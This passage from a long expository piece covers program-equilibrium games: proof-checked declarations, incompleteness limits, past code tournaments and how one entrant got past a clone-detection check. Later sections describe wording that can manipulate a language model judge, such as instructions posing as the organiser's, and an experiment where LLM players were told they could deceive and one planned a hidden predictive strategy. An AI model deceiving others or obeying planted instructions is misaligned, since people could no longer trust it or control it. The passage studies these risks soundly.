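Requiring programs to halt and declarations to be true also keeps the accepted declarations compatible, so the organiser needs no separate rule against contradictory ones. Suppose another entrant submits a program that answers within a million steps, with the declaration "I always play the opposite of my opponent's move". This declaration is false against TimedImitator, so it has no proof in a sound system, and the checker rejects the entry.

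An organiser who uses Lean has to stop entrants from leaving a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", or adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Duclaux and colleagues used no placeholders and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and the software enforces a fixed template for all their theorems about matches. A tournament organiser could similarly write the theorem and leave only the proof to the entrant.

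### Honest programs that a proof requirement excludes

Some authors will submit a true declaration but have no proof of it. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code", which may be written to cooperate but are too tangled for it to analyse within its budget. An organiser who demands proofs excludes such programs before the tournament begins.

A better programmer could rewrite tangled code, but some simple programs have true declarations that the organiser's system cannot prove at all:

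```
ContradictionBot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text is a proof of 0 = 1 in the organiser's system: play D
    else: play C
```

ContradictionBot always halts, because checking a proof takes finitely many steps. If the system is consistent, it has no proof of a contradiction, so the program cooperates with everyone. But the system cannot prove that the program does this, because that would also prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

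The organiser could adopt a stronger system, but an author could then write a ContradictionBot for that system. Barasz and colleagues point out that some pairs of players have an outcome that is undecidable in PA, in PA+1, and in every later system formed by adding the consistency of the one before. Their example is a player whose move depends on whether all these systems combined are consistent.

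FairBot, a more serious competitor than ContradictionBot, has the same problem. Its main advantage is that it never plays C against an opponent that plays D. If PA could prove this, PA could also prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that requires the additional axiom that PA is consistent. An organiser who accepted only proofs in PA would therefore reject a declaration that FairBot has this property.

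Unlike PA, PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) can prove that FairBot never plays C against an opponent that plays D. Suppose an opponent plays D against FairBot. The record of its run is a proof in PA that it plays D. If FairBot played C, it would have found a proof in PA that the opponent plays C, so PA would be inconsistent, contradicting the extra axiom. An organiser should therefore check declarations in a stronger system than the one the entries use to search for proofs.

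### True declarations that mislead

A proof covers only the property in the declaration. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a program that cooperates with every opponent except one:

```
CupodTrollBot(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that opponent_text is CupodBot: play D
    else: play C
```

CupodTrollBot's author could truthfully declare "I cooperate with CooperateBot, with DupocBot and with my own copies" without disclosing that the program defects against CupodBot. For large k, CupodBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot will defect, so it defects too and each gets 1. Against an unconditional cooperator, CupodBot would have cooperated and both would have got 2.

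DupocTrollBot does the same to DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues tested both trolls in a simulated population, with slightly different payoffs, where programs that score above average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation with their eight basic programs, and 975 did after they added the two trolls. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but not with DupocBot, which can slow the spread of DupocBot while it is still rare.

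A declaration that covers all opponents gives better protection than one that names particular programs to cooperate with. TimedImitator's declaration of reciprocity covers all opponents. If its author added a line making it defect against one particular rival, the proof of reciprocity would fail if that rival cooperates with TimedImitator within the time limit. The proof of safety would still succeed, because extra defections never violate safety.

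Restricting the language can stop a program from treating two opponents differently only if those opponents behave alike. In the logical language of Barasz and colleagues, a program cannot single out an opponent by its formatting. But if two programs in that language behave differently against some third program in it, an author can write another program that cooperates with one and defects against the other. That program's declaration might be accurate. Whether its author meant to punish bad behaviour or to harm a rival is not a property of the program.

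### Programs that defy their own declaration

Suppose every entry must begin with a line that declares its move, either "I play C" (cooperate) or "I play D" (defect). An entrant submits a program that reads its own first line and plays the other move, so the declaration is false whichever line the program begins with.

This differs from the rule "I cooperate if and only if I defect", which no move can satisfy. Here both possible declarations make sense and the program always makes a move, but changing the declaration changes the program. The author can still describe it accurately in another form, such as "I play the opposite of the move on my first line". An organiser who insists on the original form has to reject the program.

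Keeping the declaration in a separate file that programs cannot read prevents this trick. The program then makes the same move whatever its author declares, so one of the two possible declarations is true. A program can still search for a proof of what it will do and do the opposite if it finds one, since this search doesn't require reading any declaration.

### Proving that a search has failed

DupocBot, CupodBot and CupodTrollBot all make a default move when they find no proof. To predict that move, an opponent has to prove that the search fails. It would be convenient if every failed search for proofs of at most k symbols had a certificate of at most k symbols, meaning a proof that the program makes its default move. Duclaux and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this is impossible, using a program that defies proofs about itself:

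```
AntiBot(opponent_text):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot plays D against AntiBot: play C
    else: play D
```

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot plays D against its own copy. The system is sound, so AntiBot does play D. But AntiBot also finds the proof and therefore plays C. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.
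2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it plays D against its copy.
3. If every failed search had a certificate of at most k symbols, there would be a proof of that length that AntiBot plays D.
4. That is exactly the proof that step 1 ruled out. At least one failed search therefore has no certificate within its own budget.

A longer certificate exists, because there are only finitely many possible proofs of at most k symbols and the system can check that none of them works. But the certificate may be too long for an opponent with the same budget.

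This leaves some ordinary matches undecided. When DupocBot meets CupodTrollBot and both have budget k, the reasoning is as follows:

1. DupocBot's text is not CupodBot's, so a sound system has no proof that it is. CupodTrollBot's search fails and it plays C, whatever its budget.
2. DupocBot plays C if it can prove this in at most k symbols.
3. A short proof shows that the two texts differ, but this does not establish that CupodTrollBot's search fails. An inconsistent system would also prove that the texts are the same. DupocBot therefore has to rule out a contradiction of about k symbols in the proof system.
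4. If a proof of this fits within the budget, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it does not, DupocBot defects, and the payoffs are 3 for DupocBot and 0 for CupodTrollBot.

Nobody knows whether the proof fits.

### How long a proof of bounded consistency must be

A *bounded consistency* statement is the statement that no proof of at most n symbols in a given system derives a contradiction. Gödel's theorem implies that a consistent system cannot prove this for all n at once, but the system can prove it for any particular n, since that is a finite check. Pavel Pudlák asks in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) how long the shortest such proof is.

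There are two partial answers. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some number ε above zero. Pudlák also showed that a polynomial in n is enough. These bounds can be far apart. If ε were one half and the polynomial were n², for example, the shortest proof for n equal to one million would have between a thousand and a trillion symbols. The open question for DupocBot is whether about a million would be enough.

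The lower bound comes from a sentence similar to AntiBot. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) describes this sentence as meaning "I have no proof of at most n symbols". If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, so in a sound system it is true and any proof of it has more than n symbols. The bound is notable because the length of the consistency statement grows only with the number of digits in n.

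The lower bound also implies Gödel's theorem. If one proof covered every n, an author could substitute any particular number into it. This would add only about as many symbols as the number has digits, so for large n the resulting proof would be shorter than the bound allows.

Duclaux and colleagues connected the two problems. If DupocBot finds its proof about CupodTrollBot within k symbols, then the system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols. Anyone who proved that the two programs cooperate at every large budget would therefore also answer the open question. The other pairs that their theory leaves undecided depend on the same kind of proof. The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC has two such unknowns, and its outcome could be (C, C), (D, D) or (C, D).

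With unlimited searches, PrudentBot can avoid a similar problem by using PA+1. When searches have budgets, the remedy is a larger budget. Pudlák's upper bound implies that DupocBot would cooperate with CupodTrollBot if DupocBot's budget were a large enough polynomial in CupodTrollBot's. This does not help if both authors use the maximum the organiser allows.

A larger budget may not help if the opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the stronger system formed by adding the first system's consistency as an axiom. If he is right, a DupocBot that used PA could not keep up with a CupodTrollBot that used PA+1, even with a polynomially larger budget.

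An organiser who trusted only a very weak system would have a similar problem certifying that a search in PA fails. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a conjecture, by Pudlák and others, that would make such certificates impractical, because any proof in the weak system would rule out only contradictions in PA much shorter than the proof itself.

Authors can sometimes avoid the difficulty by writing their programs differently. CupodTrollBot could compare its opponent's text directly with CupodBot's instead of searching for a proof that they are the same. It would make the same moves, but a short record of the comparison would prove that it cooperates with DupocBot, so a DupocBot with a reasonable budget would cooperate in return. An author who wants others to cooperate should avoid proof searches wherever a direct test is enough.

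The open question also seems to matter little for a population of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the certificates do not fit, all 1,000 of their populations reached full cooperation. When they assumed that the certificates do fit for the eight basic programs, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

### How far to rely on the language

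The case for relying on the language is that its rules apply to every entry before the first match, including entries by dishonest authors, and do not depend on anyone noticing a trick. Twenty tests cover 20 opponents, whereas the short proof about TimedImitator covers every possible opponent. Proofs also catch honest mistakes, such as the one Critch and colleagues made about DIMCID. Writing proofs is also getting easier because AI agents can do most of the work, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues.

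A checker verifies a formula, but entrants act on what they think the formula means. A dishonest author can choose a declaration that sounds cooperative and promises nothing. "I cooperate only with programs that cooperate with me" is true of DefectBot, which never cooperates, and an official proof would make the declaration more persuasive than an unproved promise. Requiring proofs also disadvantages inventive entries most. It favours simple programs like TimedImitator, which defects against a reformatted version of itself because each runs out of steps while simulating the other. If the language accepted only programs that provably halt, it would exclude the ε-grounded FairBot, which would have cooperated in the same situation.

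The more serious objection is that declarations can mislead, but it concerns who chooses the declarations, not whether to check them. The organiser can write a few standard ones, such as safety and reciprocity, and publish with each an example of the worst program that satisfies it, which for safety is DefectBot. Entrants could then prove whichever declarations they can, and programs without proofs could still compete, labelled as unproven for opponents to see.

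## How programmed tournaments have turned out

Danielson wrote the players for his own tournament. Since 2013, hobbyists have run contests that anyone could enter, and researchers have run others in which language models write the programs. In the open contests, reading the opponent's code helped entrants much less than the theory suggests, and the winner of one contest had broken an agreement that the other players enforced by checking code.

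### The 2013 tournament in Scheme

The 2013 LessWrong tournament had 21 entries, all written in Scheme. Each program played every other once, and the highest total over the 20 matches won half a bitcoin. With the standard payoffs, every program would have scored 40 if all had always cooperated, and 20 if all had always defected. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports an average score of about 29.

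Margaret Sy won with 39 points, and the next two entries scored 38 and 36. All three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose their moves at random. Sy's program defected with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.5. Sy was also lucky, because her program cooperated in only one of its 20 matches, and the chance of it cooperating at most once was about 7%.

Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically, so a difference of four points could be pure chance. A participant therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day, and averaged the scores:

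| Author | How the program played | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every official match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Random, 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, 50% defection | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Random, 50% defection | 38 | 32.03 |
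| Three separate entrants | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

The random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place. The two programs that overtook them had defected in nearly all of their official matches. They did well because many entries cooperated with defectors and scored 0, even though they had access to the opponent's text. One commenter looked at every program that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a program that did nothing except defect.

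Quinn's program stalled so that opponents that ran it twice would exceed the time limit. Quinn expected those opponents to defect anyway, and saw a small advantage in lowering their score from 1 to 0. The stalling may have backfired at least once. HonoreDB's entry ran out of time against Quinn's program, but it cooperated with selbram's defector. Quinn might therefore have scored 3 against it by defecting immediately.

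Another commenter thought that the serious entrants had planned for one another and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. One serious entrant had published a long strategic analysis of a kind of opponent that hardly appeared. Another entrant with a complex program mostly agreed, but added that some programs had knowingly spared the simple cooperators as a side effect of trying to trick sophisticated opponents. The random programs would probably have done badly in a second tournament, because entrants would have known to check for opponents that ignore their input.

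A commenter asked whether anyone had compared the programs with their intended strategies. Nobody gave a complete answer, but several mismatches came up in the discussion. Selbram had meant to write an imitator that also tested whether its opponent could reproduce its own text properly, and had expected many other imitators and a lot of mutual cooperation. No opponent met the condition in the official run, so the program played exactly like DefectBot. HonoreDB had removed much of an entry at the last minute because it did not work on the organiser's system. Another entrant noticed before the deadline that his program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, but submitted it anyway.

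None of these authors was trying to deceive anyone, but an opponent who had relied on a description of selbram's program as an imitator would have cooperated and got 0, just as if selbram had lied.

The reruns removed the luck in the programs' random moves, but they used the same 21 entries. With fewer unconditional cooperators, or more programs that punished defection, the ranking could have been quite different. Only the winner received a prize, so an entrant could gain by taking risks or by lowering an opponent's score. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people would play if the points themselves were the reward.

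### Repeated matches and very short programs

In the 2014 LessWrong contest, programs written in Haskell played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could run their opponents before choosing a move. The organiser removed the weaker entries in elimination rounds. According to one commenter, an entry called VOFB seemed to lose out only to programs that randomised, and might have been an equilibrium strategy for a two-player match. It did not win the tournament. A program that nobody can exploit may score less than one that takes more points from weak opponents. The commenter still thought the elimination rounds had been good at selecting strategies like VOFB, because programs close to equilibrium dominated the contest.

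In another contest, on the prediction-market site Manifold, each entrant submitted a JavaScript program of at most 240 characters. That left little room to analyse an opponent, and many programs instead searched the opponent's text for a friendly phrase, as Filan described. People could bet on which program would win, and the organiser published the code that would run the matches.

Each person could submit up to three programs, one of which could be private. The organiser planned to collect the private programs only after the betting had closed. Entrants could therefore read all the public entries before submitting a private one, and put any friendly phrase that those entries searched for into a program that always defected. This put entrants who published their code at a disadvantage.

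### The CloneBot group in the Darwin Game

In October 2020 a LessWrong member who posts as lsusr ran *The Darwin Game*, a contest in which successful programs multiplied. Each entrant started with 100 copies of a program, and the contest paired all the copies at random. Each pair played at least 100 turns. On each turn both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number, and otherwise both scored nothing. Two programs could share the points equally if one played 2 while the other played 3 and they swapped numbers each turn, which gave each an average of 2.5 points per turn.

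After every round, each program's share of all the points became its share of the next round's population. Copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 points each per turn when they met. Programs could read their opponent's source code and knew the round number, but they could not store information from one round to the next. Entrants wrote in Python or in Hy, a version of Lisp that runs on Python, and lsusr added some deliberately simple programs to the population.

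The rules encouraged players to coordinate. One participant, Vanilla_cabs, organised a group whose members would all submit versions of a program called CloneBot. Each version contained shared code and a section for the member's own strategy, called the payload. Until round 90, the clones would recognise each other and share the points efficiently. After that, the payloads would take over and the members would compete.

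To detect clones, the shared code compared everything before the opponent's payload with its own text. It also checked the payload's layout to make sure the payload could not interfere with the shared part. This is partial text matching, which is safe only if the matching part controls the program. Comparing whole texts would not have let members write different strategies for the end of the game.

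Vanilla_cabs showed the code only to people who joined. A participant called Measure wanted to see the code before deciding whether to join, and asked how surprised the group would be if someone got past the check. Measure did not join. Another participant, Multicore, had meant to study the code without joining. When the code turned out not to be public, Multicore joined to read it, and planned from the start to get past the check.

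Multicore needed more than eight hours to find a way around the check. The check and Python handled one detail of the file's layout differently, so a program could contain all the shared text the check required while Python skipped part of it and ran Multicore's own strategy. The program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, still cooperated with the clones until the agreed round, but it broke the agreement by playing its own strategy against everybody else from the first round.

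Vanilla_cabs had prepared for dishonest members by leaving an obvious flaw in the code to see who would report it. Only one member did, and Vanilla_cabs distrusted that member too, because of an earlier request to make CloneBot easier to simulate. The request turned out to be honest. The group was also close to its minimum of six members, so Vanilla_cabs felt unable to turn latecomers away. Keeping the code private made the problem worse, because only members could look for flaws, and the member who looked hardest had no reason to report one. Some members had also formed a secret alliance inside the group.

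Multicore used the permission to coordinate as well. Two people who had no time to write a proper entry agreed to submit a program that Multicore designed. If an opponent opened with two 2s, the program would play 2 for the rest of the match. Against every other opponent it would play 3. EarlyBirdMimicBot could discover this by running the program, and then score 3 points a turn against it. EarlyBirdMimicBot ran no other opponents, because Multicore was so worried about harmful code. Multicore was right to worry, because Measure's entry exploited programs that ran it.

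Before the game, Multicore put the chance of winning at 50%, and the chance that EarlyBirdMimicBot would crash or fail the clone check at 30%. The organiser ended up running the contest three times, because errors affected the first two runs:

| Run | Error | EarlyBirdMimicBot | Other clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One entry was missing | In the lead when the run ended at round 500 | Eight died between rounds 42 and 60 |
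| Second | Several errors in the game software | Died in round 243 | One of them won |
| Official | None reported | The only survivor after 1,208 rounds | Died before round 90 |

*The Darwin Game* reports in its conclusion that Measure's program led the official run for the first 20 rounds, but EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it by round 40. The payloads never ran because no clone survived long enough.

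According to a participant's explanation in *The Darwin Game*, EarlyBirdMimicBot and the clones shared the points fairly, although the table makes it look as if EarlyBirdMimicBot exploited the clones. The clones became more and more aggressive towards outsiders, so they and the outsiders made each other lose points, while EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with both sides. Many of the simple programs that an aggressive player could exploit were also dying out early. For instance, one program answered each of its opponent's moves with 5 minus that number, and *The Darwin Game* lists it among the losses of round 10 in the first run.

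An early lead was a large advantage because copies of the same program lose no points when they play each other. Different programs, even when all the survivors cooperate, still lose a few points at the start of each match while they work out who plays 2 and who plays 3. The entrant with the largest share of the population meets its own copies most often, so its share keeps growing.

It is unclear how much the broken agreement contributed. Nobody reported what would have happened without Multicore's entry, and Multicore thought that a well-designed program with a better opening might have done even better. The members had clearly trusted the check too much, and one had put the probability that a clone would misbehave at 5%. *The Darwin Game* describes Measure's and Multicore's entries as the two that exploited previously unknown flaws, and they led the population from the first rounds of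 that run.

Before the contest, one member had suggested limiting each payload to a single line, which would have blocked this method but might have annoyed people into leaving. Afterwards, another thought the check should compare the original text without first splitting it into lines, and a third pointed out that the group could not be sure of finding every difference between its check and Python. The remedy for fragment matching described earlier, in which the organiser runs separate sections independently, would have avoided the problem.

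### Strategies in ordinary language

Programming ability limits who can enter these contests and how well entrants express their ideas. In *The Darwin Game*, non-programmers could submit a description of their strategy, and lsusr wrote the program for them. The description had to be mathematically precise, and lsusr threatened to disqualify anyone who was even slightly ambiguous.

Descriptions of this kind were competitive, and the third-placed entrant in the official run had not written any code. The second-placed program, CooperateBot, had a strategy that could be stated in three sentences. It opened with 2. If the two players' last moves added up to 5, it played the opponent's last move. Otherwise it chose at random, with equal probability, between the larger of the two last moves and 5 minus that number. Once one program has played 2 and the other 3, this rule makes them swap numbers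 every turn, so they share the points equally.

When an organiser translates the description, entrants have to trust the translation. The Open Strategy Dictator Game removes that step. In a dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. In this version, players publish their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model reads the descriptions and plays each one. Because the model plays the published description, a player cannot publish one strategy and submit another. Players can also give instructions that are hard to program, such as "be generous to people whose strategies are generous to others".

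One objection to the format was that players could manipulate the model through their wording. The model that plays one player's strategy has to read the opponent's strategy, which may contain sentences meant to influence the model instead of describing a rule. A player could write that any fair reader would give this player everything, or insert an instruction that appears to come from the organiser. Program games have no close counterpart to this problem, because a program that compares texts or runs its opponent does not change its own rule in response to a persuasive comment in the opponent's file.

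Vague wording causes trouble even without manipulation. "Generous" has no agreed threshold, so the model has to interpret it in each match, and two models may interpret it differently. Players can test the outcome only if the organiser publishes the exact model, its settings and its instructions. Even then, a sentence that produced a generous split in every test may produce a selfish one against a description that wasn't tested.

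### Language models that write programs

Language models can also write ordinary programs that play the game. In December 2025 Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published a two-part experiment on this. The first part tested whether models can predict what a program will do, using the 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma mentioned earlier. The programs came from a public library and averaged 76 lines, and 85 of them used random numbers. The model had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

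| Model | Original code | Comments removed and all names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Without reasoning first, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. The better models' accuracy fell by only a few percentage points when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the program's logic. All the models were less accurate on programs with random moves. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

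An error rate of one in eight would still substantially reduce the payoff of a player who cooperates based on a prediction. The test was also easier than a program game in one respect, because it covered only how a program treats an unconditional cooperator and not how it treats an opponent that might defect.

In the second part, two players based on the model Kimi-K2 competed in contests of ten stages. At each stage, both players described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten rounds, each receiving the other's current code as input. Before writing the next program, each player saw the opponent's previous code and the results so far. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its opponent. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

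There were three sets of instructions for the players. The first was simply to maximise their score. The second was to do so cooperatively and without deception, while defending themselves against exploitation. The third allowed them to mislead the opponent wherever that helped, including through the appearance or logic of their code. The players also played the Coin Game, in which they move around a grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

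The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The players still paid attention to each other. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the programs from the later stages as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The players now read each other's programs themselves between stages, and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple versions of tit for tat, and their programs became shorter and less complicated. In a repeated game a program can punish defection in the next round, so it has less need to read code. These results are therefore weak evidence about one-shot games, where a program has no earlier moves to respond to.

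Players allowed to deceive did not gain much from it. They and the plain score-maximisers took a moderate number of points from the cooperative players. All three types scored highest against cooperative players.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive strategy in full. In the ninth stage of a Coin Game, a player noticed that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule, and decided to predict the opponent's next step before choosing its own. It planned to hide this by reusing the opponent's own functions to make its program look familiar, adding a decoy function with a harmless name, and describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule.

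The finished program lacks most of the planned disguise. It has no decoy function or misleading description, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move is in plain view. The coding instructions forbade comments, which ruled out part of the plan. The judge read the players' plans as well as their code when deciding which programs were feints, so its finding that only the deceptive players used feints to any real extent may reflect what the players intended more than what an opponent would have seen.

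The researchers then calculated how a population would change if the more successful type became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceptive players were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which type won.

CliqueBot does not cooperate with a program whose text differs even slightly from its own. In a further experiment, the researchers asked two copies of DeepSeek-V3 to independently write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, and suggested methods such as searching for keywords. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

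This is much better than two independently written CliqueBots would do, but similarity may not be the reason. The instructions also advised the model to begin by cooperating and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat when the analysis was unclear. Two programs that followed only this advice would cooperate too. The same model also wrote both programs from the same instructions, and the experiment included no opponent that imitated the expected keywords and then defected.

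Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list other limits. They studied only two-player games in which each player sees all of the other's code, they did not try to prove anything about the programs, and the models had probably read about tit for tat and similar strategies during training.

### A calculated contest among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied a contest between eight programs they had chosen, without having to run any of them. They proved the outcome of every match except two, which depend on the open question about proof lengths. For those two, they assumed that DupocBot does not find its proof. They then calculated the equilibria from the resulting table.

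Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, which is the strategy of the sample entry from 2013. The other three come from programs that people submitted to the 2013 tournament:

- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
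- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that imitates its opponent.

The payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets −1. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3 instead of 2.

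Players may choose among the eight programs at random. The equilibria then fall into three groups:

| Group | Programs that the players use | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| No cooperation | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0% | 0 |

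In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The reason is easy to see from the table of outcomes. Suppose a player's opponent chooses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t and DupocBot with probability d. A player who cooperates with all three gets 2. Two alternatives limit how common the first two programs can be:

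1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the others, so it averages 3c. In an equilibrium this cannot exceed 2, so c is at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t cannot exceed 2 either.
3. The smallest possible d is what remains when c and t together are as large as these limits allow. That happens at c = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves d = 1/9.

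DupocBot prevents the other two cooperative programs from being exploited, and a small share of it is enough because these payoffs make cooperation valuable. With the standard payoffs, the same calculation requires c to be at most 1/2 and c + 2t to be at most 1, so DupocBot's smallest share rises to 1/4.

In the population simulations mentioned earlier, all 1,000 random starting mixtures of these eight programs ended in full cooperation. Universal defection was also an equilibrium, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium did not by itself guarantee this result. DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of the simulations, and DupocBot was the only survivor in eight. DupocBot made up at least 15% of every final population.

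The three survivors earn the same when they meet each other, so none has an advantage at that stage of the simulation. They differ in how well they resist newcomers. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. None of the eight programs earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against its own copies.

These results depend on the list of programs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with lists of seven, ten and twelve programs and found the same three groups of equilibria, with the same chances of cooperation. Every population reached full cooperation with the lists of seven and twelve, but a few got stuck near full defection with the list of ten, which included the two trolls. With twelve programs, CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot and could take over its role in an equilibrium, so the finding that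 DupocBot is indispensable holds only for lists without a close substitute.

The researchers left out a larger collection because they reasoned that adding strictly dominated programs would not change the equilibria. But an open contest is full of bad programs, and in 2013 those that cooperated with everyone or moved at random largely determined who won. The simulation's starting populations are also artificial, since each of the eight programs is equally likely to be common. Real entrants may rarely submit a DupocBot, and the calculation ignores the time the program would need to search for its proofs.

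### Cooperation with less information

The partial-information experiment described earlier used the same eight programs. Each program received a probability for each possible opponent, with the highest going to those most similar to the actual opponent. In one version, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most of the eight. In the other, they counted as similar if few edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

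For each probability that the programs required before cooperating, the table gives the smallest share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list had to remove to make full cooperation an equilibrium:

| Probability that the programs required | Similarity of moves | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
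| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

More cautious programs needed more information. Similarity of code was more useful to the less cautious programs, while similarity of moves was more useful to those that required a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. An organiser who can reveal only one of the two would therefore have to know how cautious the entrants are to choose the better one.

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where the programs judged by similarity of moves. In those ranges, the populations kept cycling among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches.

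The clear thresholds also depend on the assumption about the two open matches. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot does find its proofs, full cooperation was still stable at high levels of information. But among the more cautious programs it also appeared in separate ranges at low levels, with gaps between them where it was impossible, so giving the programs slightly more information about each other could end their cooperation.
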